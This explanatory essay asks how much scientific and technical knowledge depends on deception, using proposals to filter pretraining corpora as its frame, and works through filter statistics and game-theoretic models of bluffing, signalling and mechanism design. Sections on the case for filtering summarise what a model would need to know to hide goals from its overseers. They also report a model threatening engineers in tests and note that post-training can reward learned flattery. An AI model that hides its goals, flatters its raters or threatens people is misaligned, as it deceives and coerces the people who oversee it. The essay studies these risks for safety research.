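# How much scientific and technical knowledge depends on understanding deception

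## What would a deception-free training corpus leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting text that people have written. It learns first from its pretraining corpus, which covers much of the public internet along with books, papers and computer code. This corpus includes deceptive text, such as scam emails and propaganda, and a great deal of text about deception, such as spy novels, auditing manuals and papers on camouflage in moths. Some people who work on AI safety have suggested removing parts of this material, hoping that a model that has never read about deceiving people will be less able or less inclined to do it. What the corpus would lose depends on how much knowledge in fields such as cryptography, biology, accounting and literature requires the idea of a deceiver.

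### How a model learns from text, and what a filter does

Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole corpus, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens). After "Kindly settle the attached", a half-trained model might assign "invoice" a probability of 2%, which will rise much higher after it trains on enough emails. The emails aren't labeled as honest or deceptive, so the model gets better at predicting scams the same way it gets better at predicting recipes.

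In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, came next and used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training does a lot to shape behaviour, but most of what a model knows comes from the pretraining corpus.

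Filtering changes that corpus before training begins. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small language model as a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, deleted everything above a chosen threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more of the dangerous material, but also more of the ordinary chemistry that resembles it.

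A blocklist, which removes documents that contain listed terms, is cruder and takes less compute. Tice and colleagues used one to filter out discussion of AI. It flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents they had kept. *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI project on hazardous biology, removed about 10% with its own list. These methods are all forms of document filtering, which removes whole texts. Token filtering removes only the flagged words and word pieces and leaves the rest of the text in the training data.

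Whatever tool is used to filter the data, the forget set is the knowledge it is meant to remove, and the retain set is the knowledge it is meant to leave intact. Chen and colleagues' forget set was weapons knowledge, and their retain set was roughly everything else, with ordinary biology and chemistry most at risk. Damage to the retain set is called collateral loss, and in their experiment it was slight. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise reports selective effects in protein models, though these effects may not last.

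Deception is a more awkward target for filtering than weapons knowledge, which is a fairly narrow topic. Deception is also something a model might do, and removing the documents that display a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering unwanted traits out of post-training examples often works poorly. Their result concerns a later and much smaller stage of training, so it is only a warning about pretraining filters.

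### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers would also include causing someone to keep a false belief they already hold. The definition must change further to cover animals and plants, because a hog-nosed snake that plays dead puts off predators whether or not it intends anything, and whether or not the predator has anything that counts as a belief.

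The working definition of deception is therefore causing or sustaining, for one's own benefit, a false belief in another or a response suited to a false state of affairs. In biology, deception requires no intention. A signal that regularly misleads others and benefits its sender is not accidental, so benefit can distinguish deception from error, as intention does among people. Among people, "benefit" includes small gains, such as avoiding an argument by praising a spouse's dress that one finds ugly.

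Three neighbours of deception fall outside the definition:

- **Error.** Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Paul now has a false belief, but Steffi has made a mistake. (Some philosophers would call this deceiving too. Most of the recent ones cited in the encyclopedia would not.)
- **Secrecy.** Someone hides a section of the newspaper so that a friend will not read about a distant earthquake. The friend stays ignorant of the earthquake and believes nothing false about it.
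- **Fiction.** A novelist writes hundreds of pages of untrue sentences with no intention that anyone believe them.

A filter aimed at depictions of deception would remove a novel whose characters deceive one another for most of the plot, even though the novel does not deceive its readers.

Whether individual sentences are true is a poor guide to whether a text is deceptive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she means it to mislead John, because she went on a date with Valentino the night before. A filter that removed false statements would keep Mary's reply. It would also delete most novels, even though they aren't meant to deceive their readers.

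### Why anyone would want to remove it

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (Millidge, 2023) considers what a model would need to know to hide goals its makers did not intend. It would have to know that it is an AI in training, that its overseers would shut it down if they found out, what good behaviour looks like to them, how to tell a test from real use, and roughly how their tools for inspecting its internals work. Much of this is written down in a few places. As a crude filter, Millidge suggested excluding machine-learning papers and the main forums for alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend), and estimated that this would "probably" remove about 80% of the relevant text.

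One objection to leaving out alignment research is that people want AI to help with it, and a model that has never read any will be a poor assistant. Millidge proposed training without the material, testing the model, and teaching it the field afterwards if it seemed safe. He also argued that general ability would not suffer, because the forums are a tiny part of any corpus. That argument is persuasive for the forums but less so for machine learning as a whole, as Millidge partly conceded. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) makes a much narrower proposal, which is to filter out details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods. Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

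A different argument, made by Dearnaley (2023) in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, is that models deceive because they copy people. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, and pretending to be one thing while being another takes more machinery than simply being the first thing, so pretraining should remove the extra machinery unless it helps to predict the text. A model therefore learns deceit in pretraining mainly because the text contains many millions of examples of people deceiving each other. The danger comes later, when developers reward the model for answers that human raters like. If flattery sometimes earns a slightly better score, the model can reuse the flattery and pretence it learned from human text, which is far easier than inventing them.

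Dearnaley's post proposes monitoring the model rather than removing deceptive text from the training corpus. Developers would find the parts of the network that are active when the model imitates deceitful people, watch them throughout post-training, and abandon the run if they become more active than they should be. In the comments, Dearnaley warned that filtering risks models "just not understanding bad behaviors", which would leave them unprepared when they encounter such behaviors.

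The copying argument also applies to text about AI in particular. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) worries that a model which learns to predict essays about AIs with bad goals may come to behave like those AIs. Turner has also called the idea still "pretty hypothetical", in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Anthropic takes it seriously. Euronews (2026) reported that the company traced threats Claude Opus 4 made against engineers in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil. Anthropic's explanation is that safety training had not covered situations of that kind, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect. Anthropic made this diagnosis after the fact, but others have tested the idea directly. Tice and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data chose misaligned actions less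 often. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on stories about good and bad AIs mostly faded after further training.

Only one of these proposals uses deception in general as its worked example. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024), a final project for a course on AI alignment, proposes having an existing language model read every piece of the corpus and score it from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be deceptive. The model would remove pieces that score above a high threshold, rewrite those in a middle band to promote honesty, and leave the rest unchanged. Clarke put the cost at $187,500 for a corpus of 500 billion tokens, about 4.3% of the estimated cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The rewriting step is odd because an honest version of a scam email would be either a confession or an ordinary invoice, and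 it is not clear what a model should learn from either.

Clarke did not train a model to test the idea, and conceded that one trained this way might be "less effective at detecting deception in text". Other models have been trained without weapons knowledge or without most discussion of AI, but nobody appears to have published one trained on a corpus cleared of deception in general. Any figure for how much capability a model would lose is therefore an inference from those related cases.

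### Four removals and one invoice

"Removing deception" can mean several quite different things. Take a short news report, invented for the purpose:

> A building firm in Leeds buys about £600,000 of timber a year from one supplier. In March its accounts office received an email: "Our bank details have changed. Kindly settle the attached invoice by Friday." The sender had registered a web address one letter away from the supplier's and copied the layout of an old invoice. The firm's bank held the £48,000 payment because the receiving account was nine days old and the name on it did not match the supplier's. A clerk then rang the supplier on the number in the firm's own records.

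Suppose a filter can cut single sentences. The table defines the four removals and shows what each would do to the report.

| Removal | What it takes out | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only | Accounts of AI systems that deceive or scheme | Nothing, since no AI appears in it |
| Lies | Text that is itself deceptive, such as scam messages, propaganda and fabricated reports | The quoted email goes and the journalist's account stays |
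| Methods | Text that explains or depicts how deception is done | The email goes, and so does the sentence about the web address and the copied bill |
| Full | All text in which deception matters to the content, including work on detecting it | A firm in Leeds buys timber |

A scam email quoted in a newspaper report is a hard case for a filter that removes lies. The email no longer deceives anyone who reads it there, but a model trained on the report still learns its wording, so a strict filter would cut the email. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or delete the entire report, and should probably keep it, including the email, because the journalist is honest.

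Methods removal would keep some texts that lies removal should delete. One is the original email, stored unlabelled in an archive of somebody's correspondence, which is a deception but doesn't describe one. Methods removal also leaves in information that could help a deceiver. The report still gives the bank's reasons for stopping the payment, and a careful reader can infer from them that the next attempt should use an older account and get the name right. Only full removal prevents this, and it does so by deleting the bank's knowledge of how to spot the fraud.

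Millidge's plan is AI-only removal extended to the rest of machine learning. Clarke's is closest to lies removal, though much would depend on how the scoring model treated an honest article about a scam. None of the proposals involves full removal, but a filter could still end up closer to it than intended, because fraud and fraud prevention share most of their vocabulary. Chen and colleagues had a broadly similar problem when filtering text about weapons. The classifier that did best on their artificial test documents did not help on the real corpus, perhaps because a short prompt could not capture what they meant by harmful.

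### Core, applied and incidental dependence

Deleting a text does not always delete the knowledge in it, since the same result may appear in thousands of other documents that never mention a deceiver. We can judge the loss in any field by trying to state one of its results in a world that has chance, ignorance and honest mistakes, but where deception is impossible.

If no statement is possible, the result is core-dependent. An example is the clerk's phone call, which follows the rule that a change of bank details should be confirmed through a channel an impostor could not have forged. Without a possible impostor, the rule has no content, because the phone number in the email would be as good as the one on file, and probably more up to date. The rule is just as core-dependent on days when every invoice is genuine, because the deceiver only has to be possible.

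A result is applied if it can be stated without a deceiver and only some of its uses involve one. For example, comparing the name on an account with the name on the payment catches mistyped digits as well as fraud, so it would still be useful if everyone were honest. Dependence is incidental if deception appears only in the examples. A schoolbook could ask what share of the firm's yearly timber bill the false invoice came to, and the answer would be 8% even if the invoice were real.

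A document filter set to full removal would delete the documents containing the clerk's rule, the name check and the schoolbook exercise. The corpus would still cover percentages, because a vast number of other pages teach them. It would still describe the name check as a guard against typing errors, but not its most valuable use. The clerk's rule would disappear from the corpus, because nobody explains it without mentioning an impostor.

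## How could one measure the share of knowledge that involves deception?

There is no single figure, because the share depends on what one counts and which kind of removal one means. In the 95-word invented report about the timber firm, AI-only removal would delete nothing, lies removal would delete the 12 words of the quoted email (13%), methods removal would delete 35%, and full removal would delete 84%. If the filter can only keep or delete whole documents, each figure becomes either 0% or 100%.

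Counting pieces of knowledge gives different answers again. The clerk's rule about phoning the supplier takes up one sentence of the report, and a corpus might repeat it in ten thousand documents or in two. Nobody has a list of everything that can be learned from a corpus, so anyone who wants a number has to count texts by something easier to identify, such as their subject, index terms or source.

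### Topic labels and shelf numbers

Most training text now comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of unsorted web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of it into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorial, news article and product page. Large language models labelled a sample of pages, and two much smaller models, trained to imitate those labels, labelled the rest. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labelled a far larger collection, with 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents. Its subject labels are numbers from a free library classification scheme modelled on the Dewey Decimal system.

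Dewey does have a number for deceptions and hoaxes, 001.95, close to the one for flying saucers, but no librarian would shelve a cryptography textbook there. The fields that depend on deception are scattered across both schemes:

| Field | Likely topic in *Organize the Web* | Topic's share of tokens | Dewey number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Science & Technology (poker goes under Games) | 4.1% (Games 3.0%) | 519.3 |
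| Cryptology | Science & Technology, Software, or Software Development | 4.1%, 2.7%, 2.2% | 652.8 |
| Animal defence | Science & Technology | 4.1% | 591.47 |
| Financial fraud | Finance & Business | 7.5% | 364.163 |
| Military operations | Politics or History | 7.9%, 2.3% | 355.4 |

Wettig and colleagues' definitions explicitly place financial crime under business. The other placements are inferences from broader entries such as mathematics, biology and geopolitics. Dewey puts fraud under criminology, so the two schemes classify it differently.

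The percentages are for whole topics, and each field is a small part of its topic. Together the topics in the table cover about 30% of the corpus, but most of that is presumably other material, such as election coverage, mortgage advice and chemistry. The table's topics also leave out a lot of deception. Wettig and colleagues told their labelling model to classify literary writing by its contents, so a chapter about a cheating husband would probably count as Social Life. Only the format labels separate fiction from other writing, and the Creative Writing format makes up 1.9% of the corpus.

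Shelf numbers could in principle be more precise, but the useful detail in the table comes after the decimal point. The free scheme mostly stops before that point, according to Everybody's Libraries' *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*. At three digits, game theory is grouped with the rest of applied mathematics. Hojel and colleagues' data give a rough ceiling, because all of mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, and game theory classed as mathematics must be a small fraction of that. Their computing codes cover 7.5% of documents, while Wettig and colleagues' two software topics make up 4.9% of tokens. These figures differ partly because one counts documents and the other counts tokens, and partly because the two schemes draw the boundary of computing differently.

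Finer labels are also less reliable. Hojel and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often two labellers agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The model they used to produce training labels scored 0.88 against two stronger models on the first digit of the shelf number, 0.81 on two digits and 0.64 on three. They also asked six people to label documents by subject, page type, depth of reasoning and educational level. Pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54, and each person agreed more closely with the two language models used for comparison than with any of the other people. If people disagree this much about whether a page is a tutorial or how educated its reader must be, they are unlikely to do much better on whether deception "matters to the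 content".

Even a perfect count of tokens wouldn't measure knowledge. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and formats, then used the results to predict which mixture would do best on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The predicted mixture raised Science & Technology from 4.1% of tokens to 26.3%, close to the most their method allowed, and cut spam and advertisements from 2.2% to nothing. The mixture predicted to do best on a test of everyday common sense had less science than the original corpus and kept some of the spam. So losing one token in a hundred could be trivial or serious, depending on which tokens are lost and what the model is for.

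### Papers that use the word

Librarians or software attach index terms to papers in academic databases to show their subjects. The US National Library of Medicine has a term for deception, which it defines as "the act of deceiving or the fact of being deceived". The term is indexed under human behaviour, and its only listed synonym is false allegations. The University of Colorado Denver's web page *Deception* lists 17 papers under this term by the university's researchers, from 1997 to 2025. They include work on telling real smiles from fake ones and on people who sign up fraudulently for online health studies.

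Seventeen papers from one university are not enough to estimate the total for medicine, and the total under this term would be too low anyway, because fraud, malingering (faking an illness) and scientific misconduct have their own index terms. A doctor who learns to recognise malingering is learning about deception, whether or not an indexer adds the word.

Computer security has had the same problem. In *Scientometrics of Deception, Counter-deception, and Deception Detection in Cyber-space*, Stech, Heckman and colleagues (2011) studied how the field's literature treats deception. They found discussion of various deceptive tactics, but mostly in terms of the technology involved. Writers had no agreed terminology for deception, rarely used the established terms, and rarely cited researchers who had studied it in other settings. Searching for the usual terms would have missed much of this work,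 and so would following citations from the best-known deception scholars.

Stech and colleagues took this as a sign of a young field, and its vocabulary may have settled since. But older fields also use their own terms. Auditors write about "material misstatement", zoologists about "crypsis", and economists about "incentive compatibility". A cryptography proof can discuss an adversary for pages without using the word "deceive". The word "deception" also appears in articles that have nothing to do with deceiving anyone, such as those about Deception Island in Antarctica.

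Counts of research on disinformation err in the other direction. *Disinformation*, a statistical review of publications, ranks journals by how many papers they published on the subject. *Applied Cognitive Psychology* comes first with 118, ahead of every journal of communication or public health, probably because memory researchers use "misinformation" for misleading details that a witness hears after an event and later remembers as part of it. Four journals of experimental psychology account for about a fifth of the papers in the top thirty journals (259 of 1,344). An experimenter who plants a false detail is deceiving someone, so these papers have some relevance, but they are mainly about memory. The review also cites a paper on the accuracy of online first-aid advice for snake bites, where the problem is more likely to be error than deceit.

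All of these counts cover papers, which are a small part of a model's training data. Academic writing makes up 2.7% of the tokens in Wettig and colleagues' corpus.

### The Enron emails

One could also start from collections with a known history. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, and a regulator later published several hundred thousand emails from its staff. These emails make up roughly 0.15% of The Pile, a corpus assembled from named collections (reported figures differ slightly).

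That figure doesn't measure the share of deceptive text. Most of Enron's employees had no part in the fraud, and those who did also wrote about meetings, gas contracts and lunch. Deleting the collection would remove some lies, along with one of the few large public samples of ordinary office email. A developer who wanted to remove only the lies would have to read the messages, and many of the lies would look harmless to anyone who didn't know Enron's accounts.

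Lists of sources were more useful when corpora came from named collections. Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 websites with more than a thousand documents each in their 200 billion tokens of web text, and 14.7 million with fewer. A developer could list the known propaganda outlets and the archives where researchers keep scam emails, but nobody has listed the fake shop among those 14.7 million sites that was online for three weeks. This method therefore gives at best a minimum estimate for lies removal, and only if someone has checked that the listed sources consist mostly of lies. It suits AI-only removal better because a few forums hold much of the technical discussion, although stories about scheming robots can appear anywhere.

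### Why a classifier can't simply count them

Another option is to train a classifier to flag deception, run it over the corpus and report the share it flags. This works badly when the target is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 documents in a corpus of a million (2%) are core-dependent in their main point, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

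The classifier then flags 18,000 of the 20,000 core-dependent documents and 49,000 of the other 980,000. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the corpus loses 67,000 documents, or 6.7%. About 73% of the deleted documents are innocent, and 2,000 core-dependent ones are still there. In general, if p is the true share, r the rate of correct catches and f the rate of false flags, then

share removed = p·r + (1 − p)·f.

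A developer who knows r and f can work backwards from the share removed, q, to the true share:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

With the figures above, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, as it should. But f, the false-flag rate, has to be known very precisely. If the true rate is 5% but the developer believes it is 4%, the estimate rises to 3.1%. If they believe it is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.8%. The first estimate is almost four times the second, although each belief is off by only one percentage point.

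The guess of 5% for false flags is probably too high for a clear-cut topic. Wettig and colleagues' topic classifier agreed with the large model it imitated on 93.5% of the pages that the large model labelled with high confidence. The errors on the other 6.5% are spread over 24 topics, so each topic wrongly receives only about 0.3% of pages on average. At that false-flag rate, the hypothetical filter would remove 2.1% of the corpus, and only 14% of the removed documents would be wrongly flagged. But deception is harder to label than sport or cookery, because it turns up in every topic and often depends on what the writer knew. Its false-flag rate seems likely to be between 0.3% and 5%, and the damage depends heavily on where in that range it falls.

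### Estimates for the four removals

Published measurements narrow the possible shares somewhat, but the ranges below are judgements. Each range estimates the share of text that fits the definition of what would be removed, without accounting for filter errors.

| Removal | Nearest measured figure | Estimated share of the corpus (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 9.30% of pretraining data flagged by a blocklist for AI discussion of any kind | 0.05–0.5% |
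| Lies | 2.2% of tokens in spam and advertisements | 0.5–5% |
| Methods | None (Creative Writing is 1.9%, Crime & Law 3.1%) | 2–10% |
| Full | None | 5–20% |

Tice and colleagues' figure of 9.30% is far too high for AI-only removal, because most writing about AI isn't about AIs that deceive. If between one in 200 and one in 20 of the flagged documents describes such an AI, the share is about 0.05% to 0.5%.

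The figure for spam and advertisements is the closest available measure of lies, but it is rough because the category includes honest advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose. Wettig and colleagues had also cleaned the corpus first, so the raw web probably contains more spam. If a quarter of the spam and advertisements left in the corpus is deceptive, that alone gives about 0.5%. The top of the range allows for propaganda, fake reviews and dishonest sales pages, which would be classified under other formats. Anyone who counts ordinary exaggeration in marketing as deception would need a higher limit, since product pages alone make up 11.5% of the corpus.

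The estimate for full removal assumes that deception matters to the content of 30–60% of Crime & Law, 10–30% of a group of topics that cover about 39% of the corpus (politics, business, entertainment, literature, games, history and the two software topics), and 1–5% of the remaining 58%. Weighting these percentages by each topic's share of the corpus gives a total of about 5–16%. Including deceptive text that never mentions deception could bring the upper end closer to 20%. Methods removal would keep text that only mentions a deception, such as a report that someone was convicted of fraud, and much of the text about detecting deception. Its range assumes that roughly half of the text removed in full removal explains or depicts how deception is done.

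The smallest of these targets would be the hardest to filter out precisely. Suppose text about deceptive AI makes up 0.2% of documents. With the invented error rates, a filter would catch 90% of those documents and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. It would remove about 5.2% of the corpus, and around 97% of the documents it removed would not be about deceptive AI.

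## What would be left of game theory and economics?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists use it to design auctions, insurance policies, employment contracts and the rules for regulating monopolies. Some of its best-known results concern situations where nobody can deceive anyone, but many of the others are about what to do when people can misrepresent what they know.

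### Games with nothing to hide

In a game of complete information, every player knows the options and what each outcome is worth to everybody. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two suspects would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Because neither is wrong about anything, a corpus without deceivers could keep this result. It could also keep the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

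The theory of games like chess, in which both players see everything, would also survive. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) points out that deception can't happen in equilibrium in these games. Most of the older economics of prices would survive too. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes its central result, which is that under some conditions free trade allocates goods so well that no reallocation could make everyone better off.

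Even some of the mathematics of unpredictability would survive. Goalkeepers soon learn to dive left against a footballer who always shoots penalties to the left, so a good penalty taker mixes left and right at random. The goalkeeper then doesn't know which way the ball will go, but this is secrecy and involves no false belief. The mathematics used to find the best mix also gives the right amount of bluffing in poker, which does involve deception.

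### A bluffing game with one bet

Suppose Rosa and Tom are playing for a pot that already holds $1. Rosa is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case they show their hands and the better one wins the pot, or she can bet $1. If she bets, Tom can fold and let her have the pot, or call by adding $1, in which case the better hand wins the whole pot.

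If Rosa never bluffs, Tom will work out that every bet means a winning hand, and he will fold. She then gains 1 with each winning hand and nothing with each losing hand, an average of 0.50 per hand. If she bets every hand, half of her bets are bluffs, and Tom does best to call them all. Rosa then gains 2 with each winning hand and loses 1 with each losing hand, which also averages 0.50.

She does better by bluffing some of the time. Let β be the share of her bets that are bluffs. When Tom calls, he gains 2 if she is bluffing (the pot and her bet) and loses 1 if she isn't, while folding gives him 0. He is indifferent between the two when

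2β − (1 − β) = 0, so β = 1/3.

Rosa bets all of her winning hands. If she also bets half of her losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. If she bluffed less often, Tom would always fold, so she should bluff more. If she bluffed more often, he would always call, so she should stop bluffing.

Now let c be the probability that Tom calls. When Rosa bluffs, she gains the pot if he folds and loses her bet if he calls, while checking a losing hand gives her 0. She is indifferent when

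(1 − c) − c = 0, so c = 1/2.

Tom therefore calls half the time. With a winning hand, Rosa now earns 1 when he folds and 2 when he calls, or 1.5 on average. With a losing hand, she still earns 0. Her expected share rises to 0.75. For a pot P and a bet B, the same steps give β = B/(P + 2B) and c = P/(P + B).

The bluffs earn nothing on average. All of the extra 0.25 comes from winning hands, because Tom now has a reason to call. A player who could not bluff would never win more with a good hand than what was already in the pot.

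Sobel's definitions make it possible to say exactly what Rosa is doing. A lie is a message with an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. A bet has no accepted meaning, so Rosa's bluff isn't a lie. Deception depends instead on what the receiver comes to believe. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message, n, such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

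where p is less than 1 and the belief after n gives the truth some chance. If Rosa checks, Tom knows she has a losing hand, because she always bets the winning ones. If she bets a losing hand, he thinks there is only a one-third chance that it is losing. His belief after the bet is one third of the truth mixed with two thirds of a falsehood, so p = 1/3 and the bet is deceptive. It is also what Sobel calls a charade, meaning something the sender would not do if the receiver knew the truth. A bluff is a deceptive charade.

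When Tom folds to a bluff, he responds as if Rosa's hand were a winner, and she benefits, which fits the working definition of deception used here. Some economists would object that Tom isn't deceived, since he knows how often Rosa bluffs. Sobel quotes one group who consider false beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". But being right on average doesn't help Tom on the hands where he folds to a bluff.

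The same pattern appears outside card games. Sobel describes a model by Kristóf Madarász in which people with good news always report it, people with bad news sometimes claim to have good news, and the recipient checks the claim only when checking is cheap. The solution is core-dependent both here and in card games, although programs have learned to bluff just by playing.

### Used cars and diplomas

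*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how buyers' doubts about quality can destroy a market (a lemon is a bad car). Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. Only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody buys a car.

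Akerlof applied the argument to health insurance for older people. When the premium goes up, the healthiest customers leave. The remaining ones cost more to insure, so the premium has to go up again, a process called adverse selection. Akerlof cites a 1956 survey of American families in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65.

Akerlof also used the model to calculate the cost of dishonesty. The average car has a quality of 1 and would be worth 0.5 more to a buyer than to its owner, so a market that collapses loses 0.5 per car. Honest sellers bear part of this loss, which is in addition to whatever cheated customers lose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to its field when Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz.

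Spence's model of 1973 is about how an honest person can prove something that a liar would also say. As an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture points out, a firm could ask applicants whether they are good employees, but they would all say yes. Suppose that good workers produce 2 and poor workers produce 1, and that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least e years of education and 1 to everyone else. Education teaches nothing useful in this version. Each year costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker only 0.5, perhaps because good workers find studying easier. Poor workers won't imitate good ones if

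2 − e ≤ 1, so e ≥ 1,

and good workers will think the diploma worth having if

2 − 0.5e ≥ 1, so e ≤ 2.

Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two groups. The signal works because it is harder for an impostor to send than for an honest applicant. Biologists apply the same principle to signals between organisms.

Nobody in this equilibrium is deceived, since employers can tell who is good. Sobel classes the education as a charade without deception, because good workers would skip it if employers already knew who was good. They each spend at least 0.5 to prevent a fraud that never takes place. The result is still core-dependent, because employers would have no reason to require the diploma if there were no possible impostors.

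### Cheap talk

Economists call messages that cost nothing to send "cheap talk". *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) gives the example of a Merrill Lynch analyst who, according to US regulators, kept a favourable public rating on a company while its shares fell from about $22 to $4, and ridiculed it in private emails. Merrill Lynch had wanted the company's business. An analyst in this position wants investors to be somewhat more optimistic than the facts justify, but doesn't want them to lose everything.

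Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can get through when interests differ like this. Suppose a share's true quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The investor wants to act on the true figure, and the analyst wants the investor to act on a figure that is higher by b. An exact report is not credible, because the analyst would always add a bit. But a vague one can be. Suppose the analyst says only whether quality is below or above some threshold t. The investor then assumes the middle of the range, which is t/2 for "below" and (1 + t)/2 for "above". The analyst has no reason to lie if, at the threshold itself, the two responses are equally far from what the analyst wants:

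t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. The analyst can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", but nothing more precise. If b is 0.25 or more, the investor should ignore the analyst.

Whether anyone lies in these equilibria depends partly on what the words are taken to mean. Sobel shows that the analyst's reports can always be read as true but incomplete. The same equilibrium would work if the analyst said "excellent" to mean "above 0.3" and investors understood this. The reports have to be vague only because investors know the analyst would exaggerate a precise figure, so cheap talk is core-dependent.

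People are easier to fool than the equilibrium implies. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. Receivers did best by matching the true number, while senders wanted them to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher than the true one. When their interests were the same, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When their interests differed, senders exaggerated, but less than they would in any equilibrium, and receivers believed them more than they should have.

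Crawford explains this with levels of reasoning. The simplest receiver believes everything, so a sender one step ahead adds b to the true number. A receiver who expects this subtracts b, a sender who expects the subtraction adds 2b, and so on. Most people stop after a few steps. The mathematics of the equilibrium can't show where they stop, so a model would have to learn that from evidence about people misleading each other.

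### Rules for people who might lie

Mechanism design is the part of economics that starts from a desired result and works backwards to the rules that would produce it. Myerson gives the example of a single sale. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal chances, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two.

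This rule can reward lying, even though it seems fair. Suppose a seller values the object at $0 and the buyer is honest. If the seller tells the truth, the price is $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. If the seller claims a value of $80, the price is $90 half the time and there is no sale otherwise, for an average profit of $45. The seller should therefore lie, and by symmetry so should a buyer who values the object at $100.

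A plan is incentive compatible if honesty is an equilibrium. For reports, this means that for every true value t and every false value t′,

expected gain from reporting t ≥ expected gain from reporting t′.

To satisfy this, the mediator has to make lying less attractive. Among plans that treat the two sides alike, the one with the most trade has an eager seller (who values the item at $0) and an eager buyer (who values it at $100) trade at $50. When only one side is eager, the price is $20 or $80, whichever the reluctant side can just accept, and the mediator blocks the sale at random one time in six. An eager seller now expects to gain $33.33 whether they lie or not, so they no longer have a reason to lie. But one time in twelve, two people who would both gain from a trade don't make it. If neither could lie, the original plan would work and they would make every worthwhile trade.

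Myerson and several others also proved that the mediator loses nothing by considering only honest plans, a result called the revelation principle. If people in any institution misreport in whatever way suits them best, a trustworthy mediator could instead ask them for the truth, work out the lies each would have told, and recommend whatever those lies would have led to. Anyone who gained by lying to this mediator would also have gained by changing their lies in the original institution, but they were already telling the lies that suited them best. An economist can therefore search only the incentive-compatible sets of rules instead of every possible one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the method with solving problems that would otherwise have been "effectively intractable", and names auctions and regulation among its uses.

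The principle has limits. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that competing designers can gain by telling different people different things about how their rules work, which the standard method doesn't allow for.

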